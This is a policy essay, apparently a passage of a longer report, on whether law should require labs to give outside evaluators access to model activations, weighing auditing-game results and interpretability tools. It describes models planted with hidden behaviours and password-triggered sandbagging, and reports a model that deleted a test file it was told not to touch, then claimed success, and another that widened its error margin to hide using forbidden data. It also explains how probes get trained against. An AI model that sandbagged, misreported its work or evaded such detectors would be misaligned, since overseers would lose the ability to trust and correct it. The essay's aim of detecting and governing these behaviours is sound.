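Nobody knows what hidden flaws a lab's model has, so it is hard to tell whether a tool has missed one. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team plant a flaw in a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, try to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden flaw, an objective to exploit errors in how its work was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, the teams that succeeded had access to the weights and training data, while the team limited to an API failed. This favours deeper access, but it doesn't show that activations made the difference, since the teams could also have found the objective by searching the training data.

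*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem. Auditors had to say which of five models were sandbagging, meaning underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. The team that planted the flaws had made two of the models do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but could have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, that might make them look suspicious.

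In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would average two and a half. They missed one sandbagger and mistook all three honest models for sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Deception probes flagged one of them across many tests, but the odd habits also caused false positives, and the auditors couldn't tell which probe results to trust.

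The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a different test was less reliable, because a model that sandbagged selectively could improve on one test and keep underperforming on another.

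The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the same game, calls white-box methods "significantly more promising" than black-box ones. The comparison is fair, but the auditors had both kinds and still lost. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best, and Charnock and colleagues put it at AL2, one level below full access to activations. However, fine-tuning requires a correct answer to train on, which open-ended tasks may not have.

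Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a practice round, which was too few to estimate how often any method works. They also trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought, or might resist fine-tuning better than these models did.

### When prompts beat activations

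Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named ten suspected behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

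With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools each used another AI model to write a varied batch of prompts:

- Continuing plain text outside the chat format raised success to 58.0%.
- Writing the user's next message instead of a reply raised it to 53.2%.
- Continuing a reply whose opening words were already in place raised it to 51.6%.

None of these tools needs activations, but a lab's ordinary chat service may not allow their use, so an external evaluator might still have to ask for special access. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone, so the improvement came from trying many different prompts.

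The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as though it were the last. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Examples of not confessing | 6.7 points better |
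| From conversations showing it | Examples of not confessing | About the same |
| From documents describing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations showing it | The same, plus penalties for confessing | 3.8 points worse |

White-box tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. On the hardest group (bottom row), nothing worked well, and no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

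These results seem to contradict those of the sandbagging game, where black-box methods did worst. I think the difference is how much the outputs reveal. A model that favours Russia will do so in its answers once someone raises the right subject, and a large batch of varied prompts is a good way to find that subject. A sandbagger that imitates a weaker model gives the same wrong answers as an honest weak model would, so more prompts only produce more of them. Goyal and colleagues found much the same contrast between the fairness gap, which more queries can measure, and the swapped responses, which the prediction alone could never reveal.

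AuditBench may also understate what white-box tools can do. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the same tools better. But the benchmark could also overstate the tools' value, because all the hidden behaviours came from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually readable traces in a model's activations. Flaws that arise more gradually in training could be harder to find with white-box tools.

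### Sparse autoencoders since 2025

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into labelled features, had given disappointing results on practical tasks, and the team gave the method lower priority. AuditBench largely supports that assessment, since sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders have still proved useful when researchers want to know what changed in a model but don't yet have a hypothesis. Anthropic compares the features that are active at different stages of a model's training. The comparison showed a large rise in evaluation awareness on alignment tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nothing particularly concerning for Opus 4.6. Sparse autoencoders also showed promise in the sandbagging game, but only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

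The bigger change since 2025 is that researchers can now use a verbaliser to get plain-language descriptions of activations. In one training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had orders not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic's verbaliser produced descriptions about grading at roughly 10% of tokens, although the model never wrote about grading and the sparse autoencoder turned up no feature for it. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one and trusts the verbaliser because the signal was so persistent. That is reasonable, but persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verbaliser that gets a situation wrong may well do so at every token.

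### Finding a flaw

An evaluator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model mostly needs ideas about where to look, and can get them from activations. One of the AuditBench behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of the model, the agent found this scepticism in one run out of 16 with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about specific policies. Yet with two of the prompting tools, it found the same flaw in 15 runs.

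Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped find this. Having the model write the user's messages worked, because it kept inventing users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent noticed this and then tested how the model treated people from different labs.

White-box tools can also waste an evaluator's time. Steering towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. An evaluator can also fail to use a good clue. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the flaw.

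Prompting widely is therefore the better way to start a search, at least until the tools or their users improve. Access to activations becomes more valuable when the evaluator has reason to suspect something the outputs would not show, such as sandbagging.

### Confirming one

Activations are more useful once an evaluator has a suspicious transcript to investigate. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read the database records that contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

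The model wrote openly about how wide to make the margin, so anyone reading its chain of thought could have caught the cover-up. The internal features helped show whether the model had gone looking for the answer. No features linked to wrongdoing were active when it wrote the search, and those linked to cheating became active only once the answer appeared, so it probably found the answer by accident. An evaluator would want to know this because a model that seeks out forbidden answers is a different problem from one that comes across them and keeps quiet.

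A model's internals can sometimes point to the cause of its behaviour. In training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24, yet kept writing 48. The training data wrongly marked 48 as correct. Anthropic traced the "48" to a feature that was already active while the model read the question, and an activation oracle's description included "the standard answer is 48". Together, these findings suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

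Labels on features can mislead, however. When Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use, Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The model then refused to continue more often, although the label suggests it would search harder. Anthropic thinks such features also carry a negative connotation, which triggers a refusal at high strength. An evaluator who saw only that the feature was active couldn't tell whether the model was about to break a rule or stop, and would have to steer the model with that feature at several strengths to find out.

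Access to training data sometimes explained more than access to internals. Anthropic tried to work out why training had made Mythos Preview more likely to cheat on tasks and exceed its instructions. It struggled to tie the change to particular internal representations, but in some cases a simple text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. An outside evaluator could have run that search without access to activations if the lab had shared the data.

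### Ruling one out

The evidence is weakest for the conclusion evaluators and regulators most want, that a model has no hidden flaw. For example, when Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, another model graded 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers read the ones it flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging. They also compared the model's scores on about 200 tasks at successive stages of training and found that it had got worse on eight. They could explain six of these declines and suspected the other two were harmless variation, but had no clear explanation for them. Anthropic says that subtle sandbagging the model never put into words "could easily go undetected" by such a check.

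A clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw when the search method misses many flaws. For a rough estimate, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. They search with a method that finds 58% of flaws, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 30%. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and an empty search at that rate would lower the chance only to 44%. Access to activations would make a clean result stronger evidence only if it raised the success rate, and on those models the white-box tools lowered it slightly.

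White-box work can still rule out narrower claims. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 two sets of questions about laboratory biology while suppressing the directions linked to evaluation awareness and to refusal. The model's scores did not change significantly. This is evidence against the worry that the model was holding back on these questions because it recognised a test or considered them dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the recognition the suppression removed, and on the blackmail test it removed only part.

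## The argument for a mandate and the objections to it

Activations can help an evaluator confirm or explain a suspicion about a model, but they seldom show that it has no hidden flaw. To justify a legal duty, advocates have to claim more than that internals are informative. They don't set out their argument step by step, but it comes to five claims:

1. Behavioural tests are losing their value as evidence.
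2. Access to internals restores some of that value.
3. Labs will not give enough access unless the law requires it.
4. A law can state the duty without prescribing an immature method or exposing the labs' secrets.
5. The benefit is greater than the cost.

A claim can be true of one of the four duties (access, use, disclosure and understanding) but not another, so an objection that rules out one law may not rule out another.

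Casper and colleagues made most of this case in 2024. Apollo Research and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI labs, updated it in May 2026. They ask for a fixed minimum of access that includes activations, a steerable version of the model wherever the lab uses one in its own tests, and access parity. Evaluators gain work and influence from rules like these. Apollo's business is testing models, and three of Casper's co-authors worked there. Labs have reason to oppose the rules, because deeper access could expose trade secrets, delay releases or reveal something embarrassing.

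### What behavioural tests can't establish

Casper and colleagues begin by pointing out that querying any model can reveal a fault, but no finite number of queries can show that it has none unless the evaluator makes assumptions about the untested inputs.

Other industries have good grounds for such assumptions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of crash tests. Regulators can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves less acceleration. Nobody has an equivalent scientific law for language models. Suppose a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests, and every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help". A model that has learned to refuse only when it sees that word will pass the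 test, but it will still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using the word.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), even if the request is the same. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compared questioning a model to detect deceit with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

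A defender of behavioural tests can object that a less reliable test may still be good enough, and that making it more realistic could take fewer resources than opening the model's internals to evaluators. Some results also need no evidence from the model's activations. If a model breaks into a test network, that alone shows it can. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in its own models, most of the behaviour it measured changed little.

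This objection succeeds for abilities that a model displays but is weaker for those it might hide. A more realistic test helps only if the model mistakes it for real use, and evaluators can check that only by relying on what the model writes or examining its activations. Records of real use avoid the problem, but for a new model they arrive after the release decision. The claim therefore holds for deception, sandbagging and other behaviour that may depend on whether someone is watching. Apollo and AVERI similarly limit their argument to tests for loss of control.

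### How much internals restore

Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to internals could add. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model uses people's politics to tell them what they want to hear. Chatting with the model can produce examples of this flattery but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

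Such a test would rarely be conclusive. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere, whether or not the model uses it. If one classifier finds nothing, a better one might. The example shows the kind of evidence activations could provide, but evaluators can seldom get it.

Apollo argues, more modestly, that safety training may stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal's internal representation, so activations could reveal a goal that the outputs no longer show. The main objection is that the tools for finding such representations work badly on new cases. For instance, the deception probes that Goyal and colleagues trained did little better than chance on some kinds of lie that weren't in the training data.

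*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) is the best-known statement of this doubt from inside the field. Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which a mandate would cover, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He doesn't expect current research in interpretability or any other area to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several layers of defence.

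He has since moved further towards simple methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that interpretability won't be able to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doubts anything else will. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained why his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work it could test on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

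Nanda's position counts against relying on interpretability alone, and against any law that treats a clean scan as proof of safety, but it is a poor argument against access. He was writing about systems far more capable than those evaluators examine now. He also thinks that people often judge black-box methods more harshly than interpretability, though neither is highly reliable, and that the two together could be more robust than either alone. An older post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, goes further and argues that anything you want to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. AuditBench gives this some support, since varied prompts revealed more of its hidden behaviours than any white-box tool did.

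A method can be worse than another and still be worth adding. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of hidden flaws and probes miss 60%. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 24%. If the probes catch only flaws that the tests already catch, the evaluator still misses 40%. The value of access depends on how often the two kinds of method miss the same flaws, and nobody has measured this for flaws that arise in ordinary training. The sandbagging game is discouraging, because the auditors used both kinds of method and still did badly. Anthropic found evaluation awareness that Mythos Preview never put into words, which is more encouraging, because someone reading only the model's text would have missed most of it.

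### Training against the detector

Apollo also says that training suppresses signals in the activations less easily than signals in the outputs. This is plausible as long as nobody trains on the activations. If a lab penalises a model whenever a probe flags it for lying, training can make the model more honest, or it can change how the model represents a lie so that the probe no longer detects it. Both changes reduce the penalty, so the probe's score can't show which one happened.

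A lab can cause the same problem without intending to. Suppose it trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the fewest alarms from the probe. That version may be the most honest, or it may be the one on which the probe works worst.

The usual precaution is to keep some detectors out of training and out of the choice between versions, and use them only for a final check. A lab can do this, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it did. If an external evaluator builds a probe after training ends and doesn't show it to the lab, the lab can't have trained against it. This is a reason to give outsiders access and not just require labs to use interpretability themselves. Under a disclosure duty, some details of probes should still go only to evaluators and the regulator, because the next model may learn from a probe's training examples if they are published.

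Evidence from a model's internals might also fail to convince anyone. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that people could persuade others that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. A regulator that blocked a release because of a probe score would probably struggle to defend the decision in court. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using activations to decide where to look, then trying to get the model to produce the deceptive behaviour. If they fail, the activations still give them a reason for more testing, but probably not enough to stop a release.

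### Whether labs would open up anyway

Casper and colleagues argue that without a legal requirement, labs have strong incentives to limit access. Outsiders might leak secrets or expose weak performance and careless risk management, which could damage a lab's reputation and make it legally liable. As far as the public knew in January 2024, every external audit of a leading model had been black-box. They warn that existing practices like this tend to become the standard when governments write rules. They also cite lobbying by Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Google was partly right about source code, but its claim is not an argument against access to weights or activations.

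Much of this evidence is now old. Labs have since shared raw chains of thought, training records and internal documents. Anthropic says it is giving a METR team employee-like access and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If this continues, a law might only lock in the access evaluators could have negotiated themselves, or even reduce it.

The trend toward voluntary access is real, but it is uneven and labs can reverse it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors, the most generous so far, don't promise any of the non-profits access to activations. Voluntary access also tends to fail where it matters most, because a lab that suspects its model has a serious fault has the most to lose by letting evaluators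 examine it.

The labs disagree on how much the law should require. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), citing The Information, describes a proposal to make large developers hire outside evaluators every four months. Google and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI wanted the state to copy Illinois's annual audits instead. Anthropic's support seems to show good faith, but a lab that already invites evaluators also gains from a rule that imposes the same cost on its rivals.

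Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists what an outside evaluator should receive from a lab, including its most capable models, its unredacted risk reports and system cards, and reasonable answers to questions. It doesn't mention activations. So even the lab that has argued hardest for mandatory evaluation does not explicitly ask the law to open its models' internals.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws that passed up to June 2026 mostly mirrored what companies already did, while stricter bills failed. If that pattern continues, the access labs grant voluntarily in the next year or two will influence what the law later requires, so evaluators have a reason to ask for activations now even if they expect a statute.

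### What a law should ask for

In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed requiring labs to perform an "AI MRI", his term for a scan that would reveal a model's problems, because the practice was so undeveloped that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring labs to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which labs were behaving responsibly. He thought interpretability would probably become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

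Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from its work, so a duty to use interpretability would probably have hurt its competitors more. That makes Amodei's objection to such a duty more credible, although it would also have bound his own company.

By June 2026 Amodei wanted much more regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory third-party testing and for government power to block dangerous models, following the example of US aviation regulation. He says he earlier supported transparency because rules written too soon could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, but that now "the risks are clearly here". He changed his mind because of the danger, not because interpretability had matured, so his new position leaves his earlier objection unanswered.

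But the old objection was to requiring a particular kind of method. A legislature can require labs to let evaluators read activations without knowing which probe works, and Amodei himself favoured disclosure. A duty to use interpretability is therefore still defensible as a rule about process.

A legal duty to understand the model would be unworkable. Stanovsky and colleagues review two ways researchers have tried to guarantee what a network will do. One is mathematical verification, but even proving that a language model will always begin a sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves efficiently at scale. The other is to train a smaller model to imitate the large one, but the smaller model performs worse and is still too complex to understand. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses should require human approval.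 Their view that regulation needs a causal theory is open to doubt, since regulators approve drugs on the basis of trials even when nobody knows exactly how those drugs work. But drug trials rely on future patients resembling those in the trial. The equivalent assumption for AI, that a model will behave in use as it does in tests, may not hold if the model can recognise a test.

Apollo and Charnock and colleagues disagree about what access the European Code already implies. Apollo counts activations as part of state-of-the-art access for tests of loss of control. Charnock and colleagues equate the state of the art with AL2, their middle level of access, and class full activations as "more innovative". A law that required only "state-of-the-art" access would leave labs and evaluators to argue about what that includes before every release, which is a good reason to name activations in the rule.

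### Compliance on paper

In another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urges governments to intervene as surgically as possible. Lockwood quotes the essay's warning that prescriptive laws may lead to "safety theater", meaning tests that waste time without improving safety. Casper and colleagues similarly worry that shallow audits may lead the public to trust a model too much.

A lab would find it harder to fake compliance with a duty to give evaluators access than with a duty to use interpretability, but it could still provide an interface that is slow, badly documented or connected to the wrong version of the model. Two checks would catch most of these problems. Tlaie and Farrell suggest comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the model's files that change if anyone alters a single weight. If the lab registers the hash of the model it plans to release,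 evaluators can confirm that they are testing the same one. Evaluators could also begin by repeating a result that the lab has already obtained with its own tools. If they can't reproduce it, there is a problem with either the interface or the result.

The law would also need a penalty. Under Anthropic's framework, if an evaluator lacked the time or access for a proper evaluation, a government agency could fine the lab or prohibit it from deploying further models until it corrected the problem. The provision is useful even though the framework doesn't name activations, because an evaluator could explain why the evaluation needed them and let the agency decide.

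The evaluator, rather than the lab, may comply only on paper. If labs choose and pay their evaluators, they may favor those who ask for the least, such as those who never request activations. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and proposes that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would improve white-box work more than adding access rights would, because those rights do little good if evaluators are afraid to use them.

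### Access parity and the incentive to look

Access parity can discourage labs from building new interpretability tools. Without parity, a lab builds a tool if it is worth more to the lab than it costs to build. With parity, the tool must be worth more than the combined cost of building it and giving outsiders equivalent access. If a tool is worth 10 to the lab and costs 6 to build, the lab will build it, but not if sharing it costs another 5.

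The engineering part of D may be small, since the lab has already built the tool. The larger part comes from what outsiders might find with the tool, and it grows as the tool improves. Parity could therefore discourage labs from building the tools that reveal the most, and reward a lab that never looks inside its models.

Apollo's fixed minimum of access is the best answer. If evaluators can always read activations, they can find some faults even when the lab has built no tool of its own, so a lab gains less by remaining ignorant. In the formula, D shrinks to the difference between what outsiders can do with the lab's tool and without it. That difference may still be large if the tool took a year to develop. A duty to use interpretability would also help, because a lab that had to record how it studied its models could not decline to study them.

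The rule would also need to define carefully when it applies. Apollo's wording covers cases where a lab's internal evaluations relied on a form of access. A lab could avoid this by having its research team run the experiment and classifying it as research, leaving the official evaluators with ordinary queries. Parity would be safer if it applied to any tool that the lab has used to look for dangerous behaviour in the model it is about to release, whoever used it. To protect early research, the law could exempt experimental tools for some months, provided that the lab told the regulator about any worrying results and didn't cite reassuring ones.

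Parity without a minimum would probably do some harm. With one, the incentive problem is tolerable, though nobody has tested how labs would respond.

### Access without a copy of the weights

Labs have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. But there are several ways for evaluators to run their computations without having a copy of the weights.

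The simplest arrangement is for evaluators to work at the lab. The lab screens them, gives them temporary accounts, and seats them at its own computers in a room with no outside connection. They can run any program on the model, and someone checks what they take with them when they leave. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work, but doubt that governments, which may fear espionage, will accept foreign evaluators in their labs without an international agreement.

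Evaluators can also work remotely in an isolated environment. In the most ambitious version, a trusted execution environment, the processor shields the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The lab loads its encrypted weights and the evaluator loads encrypted tests. The processor decrypts both inside the shielded memory, runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. This protects both the lab's weights and the evaluator's tests.

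A third option is an interface through which the evaluator sends a text and names a layer, and the lab's server returns the activations for the chosen tokens. For steering, the evaluator also sends a direction and a strength, and the server applies them while the model writes its reply. OpenAI has long offered customers fine-tuning similarly, changing the weights on its own servers without handing them over.

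Casper and colleagues also describe a method in which evaluators get full access to a mock version of the model. The evaluators write and debug their programs on it, then submit them to run on the real one.

| Method | What it protects | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | The weights, and most documents if someone checks what leaves | What evaluators remember; the evaluators' tests | Travel, escorts and a secure room |
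| Trusted execution environment | The weights from the evaluator, and the tests from the lab | Whatever the results reveal | Unproven on the largest models; all parties must be online at once |
| Interface for activations and steering | The weights, the code and the lab's other systems | Some details of the model's design; the tests, if the lab logs them | Engineers to build it; evaluators can do only what it permits |
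| Mock model | The real model, until the lab has checked the program | Whatever the results reveal | Another round of submissions after every surprise |

An interface is probably the best starting point for most white-box work, with on-site visits for experiments it doesn't support. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered trusted execution environments very promising but didn't know whether these could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for language models.

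An interface can leak a model's weights if its designers are careless. Much of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. Suppose x and y each have 10,000 entries. An evaluator who sees both for one token has 10,000 equations about the grid's 100 million weights. With 10,000 sufficiently different tokens, the evaluator can solve for every weight. The interface should therefore avoid returning both x and y for the same multiplication. Some legitimate experiments may need both, so Casper and colleagues want a process for labs to object to particular requests and for someone to adjudicate.

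A limit on how much data can leave the lab's servers gives broader protection. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The activations at one layer for 100,000 tokens, with 10,000 numbers per token at the same precision, take up 2 gigabytes. If the lab capped exports at 10 gigabytes a day, an evaluator could export five such batches a day, but copying the weights would take 200 days. A thief could compress the weights, so the cap would need a safety margin. Evaluators who train their probes on the lab's servers could work under a much lower cap, because they would need to export only the scores.

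Neither precaution helps if someone steals an evaluator's password. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole an API key, though only for public models. Evaluators are usually smaller than labs and may be easier to attack. Yet labs already give evaluators versions of their models without safeguards, which are more dangerous than activations. A thief who could use one might get help with a cyberattack the same day, while stolen activations would mostly interest a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that access to the safety filters is also more sensitive, because it could show an attacker how to get past them. A law could grant access to activations without granting the rest of AL3.

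Contracts and professional rules can protect secrets where technology doesn't. Financial auditors see valuable secrets under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and laws on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a lab's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because labs regularly try to hire one another's researchers. But evaluators who work for several labs can also carry ideas between them, even under a confidentiality agreement, because they can't forget what they learned. Tlaie and Farrell add that such agreements should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

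Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse access, though it is a reason to specify the method carefully. Apollo concedes that researchers still have to work out the technical details of secure environments, so a legislature should give labs time to build them and not prescribe a particular technology.

### Who would do the work, and what it would cost

The most practical objection is that few evaluators could use the access. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. White-box work needs people who can build a probe, choose sensible controls and recognise when a tool is producing nonsense, and labs compete to hire them. If every release required a white-box audit, the few qualified evaluators would have to rush, and unqualified ones would take the rest of the work.

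Tlaie and Farrell reply that this is a reason to begin early, because standards set now will be hard to change later. They would start with the most capable models and the highest-stakes uses. Anthropic wants governments to set standards for evaluators and arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one lab for money. Evaluators also need access to the largest models to learn how to examine them.

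A better answer is to grant access on request instead of requiring it in every audit. A qualified evaluator would explain which risk they wanted to study and why behavioural tests were not enough to assess it, and the lab would have to agree or explain its refusal to the regulator. A shortage of evaluators would then lead to fewer requests instead of delaying model releases. The lab would still have to build the interface, but it probably has similar tools for its own researchers. Charnock and colleagues warn that supervising outsiders also takes up experienced staff's time. They suggest standard terms and a single liaison, which should reduce the burden but not remove it.

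Opponents of regulation see a larger drawback. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, compared Amodei's proposals to the US offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't show that this particular rule is worth having. The comparison with other industries favours a mandate only if the mandate imposes little burden, and nobody has estimated what its delays would cost or how many dangerous releases access to internals would prevent.

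The four duties fare differently under that condition. Disclosure meets it and burdens labs the least. Even Amodei's case for waiting included disclosure, though labs should send the details of some detectors only to evaluators and the regulator. Access also meets the condition if the law limits it to risks that a model might hide, to qualified evaluators, and to secure methods that leave the weights with the lab. A duty to use interpretability is worth having if it requires labs to plan, record and justify the work, but mainly alongside access, because without access outsiders can't tell whether a lab did the work carefully or just filed the paperwork.

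The duty to understand a model fails because it demands too much, as well as because of its method. If a regulator took the word "understand" seriously, no lab could meet the standard today, and the duty would amount to a ban on new frontier models. People who want such a ban should argue for it openly, on the grounds that the models are too dangerous to release, instead of presenting it as a rule about interpretability.

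## How evaluators can rank competing safety demands

Access to models' internals competes with other safety demands, such as raw chains of thought, incident reports, better security and the right to publish. Evaluators have few staff, labs grant only part of what evaluators request, and each duty added to a bill gives someone another reason to oppose it. Even a worthwhile rule may therefore not be the best one to ask for first.

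### Three decisions

People who call a demand a priority may mean that evaluators should ask labs for it first, that evaluators should spend their time on it, or that legislators should write it into law. A demand can rank high on one of these and low on another.

A good first request is one that the lab can grant quickly and that makes later work easier, such as a list of the tests its staff ran. Evaluators can read the list in an afternoon, so it takes little time from their other work. If labs hand it over when asked, a law requiring it isn't urgent.

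Outside evaluators can do little themselves to protect a model's weights from theft, but a government can require that protection or help pay for it. In March 2025, METR sent the US government a list of priority actions, the first of which was to improve labs' information security and internal controls. METR spends its own time mostly on assessing what models do and whether labs would notice. These priorities are consistent because the government and a small non-profit are good at different things.

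Securing the right to publish takes evaluators almost no time, but having it affects how useful the rest of their work is. Evaluators should settle it before they start, while they can still credibly threaten not to take part.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | Question | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is the risk, and how much harm would it do? | Looking only at the worst outcome |
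| Marginal value | How much would the measure reduce the risk, given the measures already in place? | Crediting it with faults that cheaper tests also find |
| Cost to each side | What would it take from the lab, and what from evaluators? | Treating a week of a lab's time and a week of an evaluator's as equally scarce |
| Substitution | Could another measure do the same job? | Comparing the measure with doing nothing |
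| Order | Does it have to come before other measures, or after them? | Asking for data that nobody can yet analyse |
| Would it happen anyway? | Would labs do it without the demand? | Counting a lab's existing plans as a success |

Scoring each demand from 1 to 5 on every criterion and adding up the scores can rank the demands wrongly. It counts some things twice, because a measure with a good substitute already has a low marginal value. It also gives a measure that does nothing about a severe risk the top score for severity, even though the measure is worthless.

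A better way to rank demands is to multiply the estimated harm a measure would prevent by the chance that the demand causes labs to adopt it, then divide by the amount of the scarcest resource the demand uses. Suppose one measure would prevent 6 units of harm, but there is a 90% chance that labs will adopt it anyway. Demanding it can add at most 0.6 units of expected benefit. A measure that would prevent only 2 units, but that no lab would adopt unprompted, could add up to 2, more than three times as much.

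The scarcest resource depends on the decision. When evaluators decide how to spend their time, it is weeks of skilled work. When they make a request to a lab, it may be goodwill, and when they seek a law, it is probably political support. Evaluators also need to consider the order of measures separately, because a measure that is worthless today may become valuable once another is in place.

### What a test is worth

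The standard way to value a test in decision theory is to calculate its value of information, which is the expected loss if people decide without the test minus the expected loss if they decide with it. The test is worth paying for if this value is greater than its cost.

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend and conceals them. Releasing a misaligned model causes a loss of 100, holding back a sound one causes a loss of 10, and the other outcomes cause no loss. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 from releasing the model and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from holding it back, so the lab should release it.

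With a test, the lab releases the model if the test finds nothing and holds it back if the test raises an alarm. Let p be the chance of misalignment, c the share of misaligned models that the test catches, and f the share of sound models that set off a false alarm. The expected loss is then

p × (1 − c) × 100 + (1 − p) × f × 10

The first part is the loss from misaligned models that the test misses, and the second is the loss from false alarms. For a behavioural test that catches 50% of misaligned models and has a 5% false alarm rate, the total loss is 2.5 + 0.475 = 2.975, so the test is worth 2.025.

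| Tests used | Catch rate | Expected loss | Gain from adding white-box methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | – |
| Behavioural | 50% | 2.975 | – |
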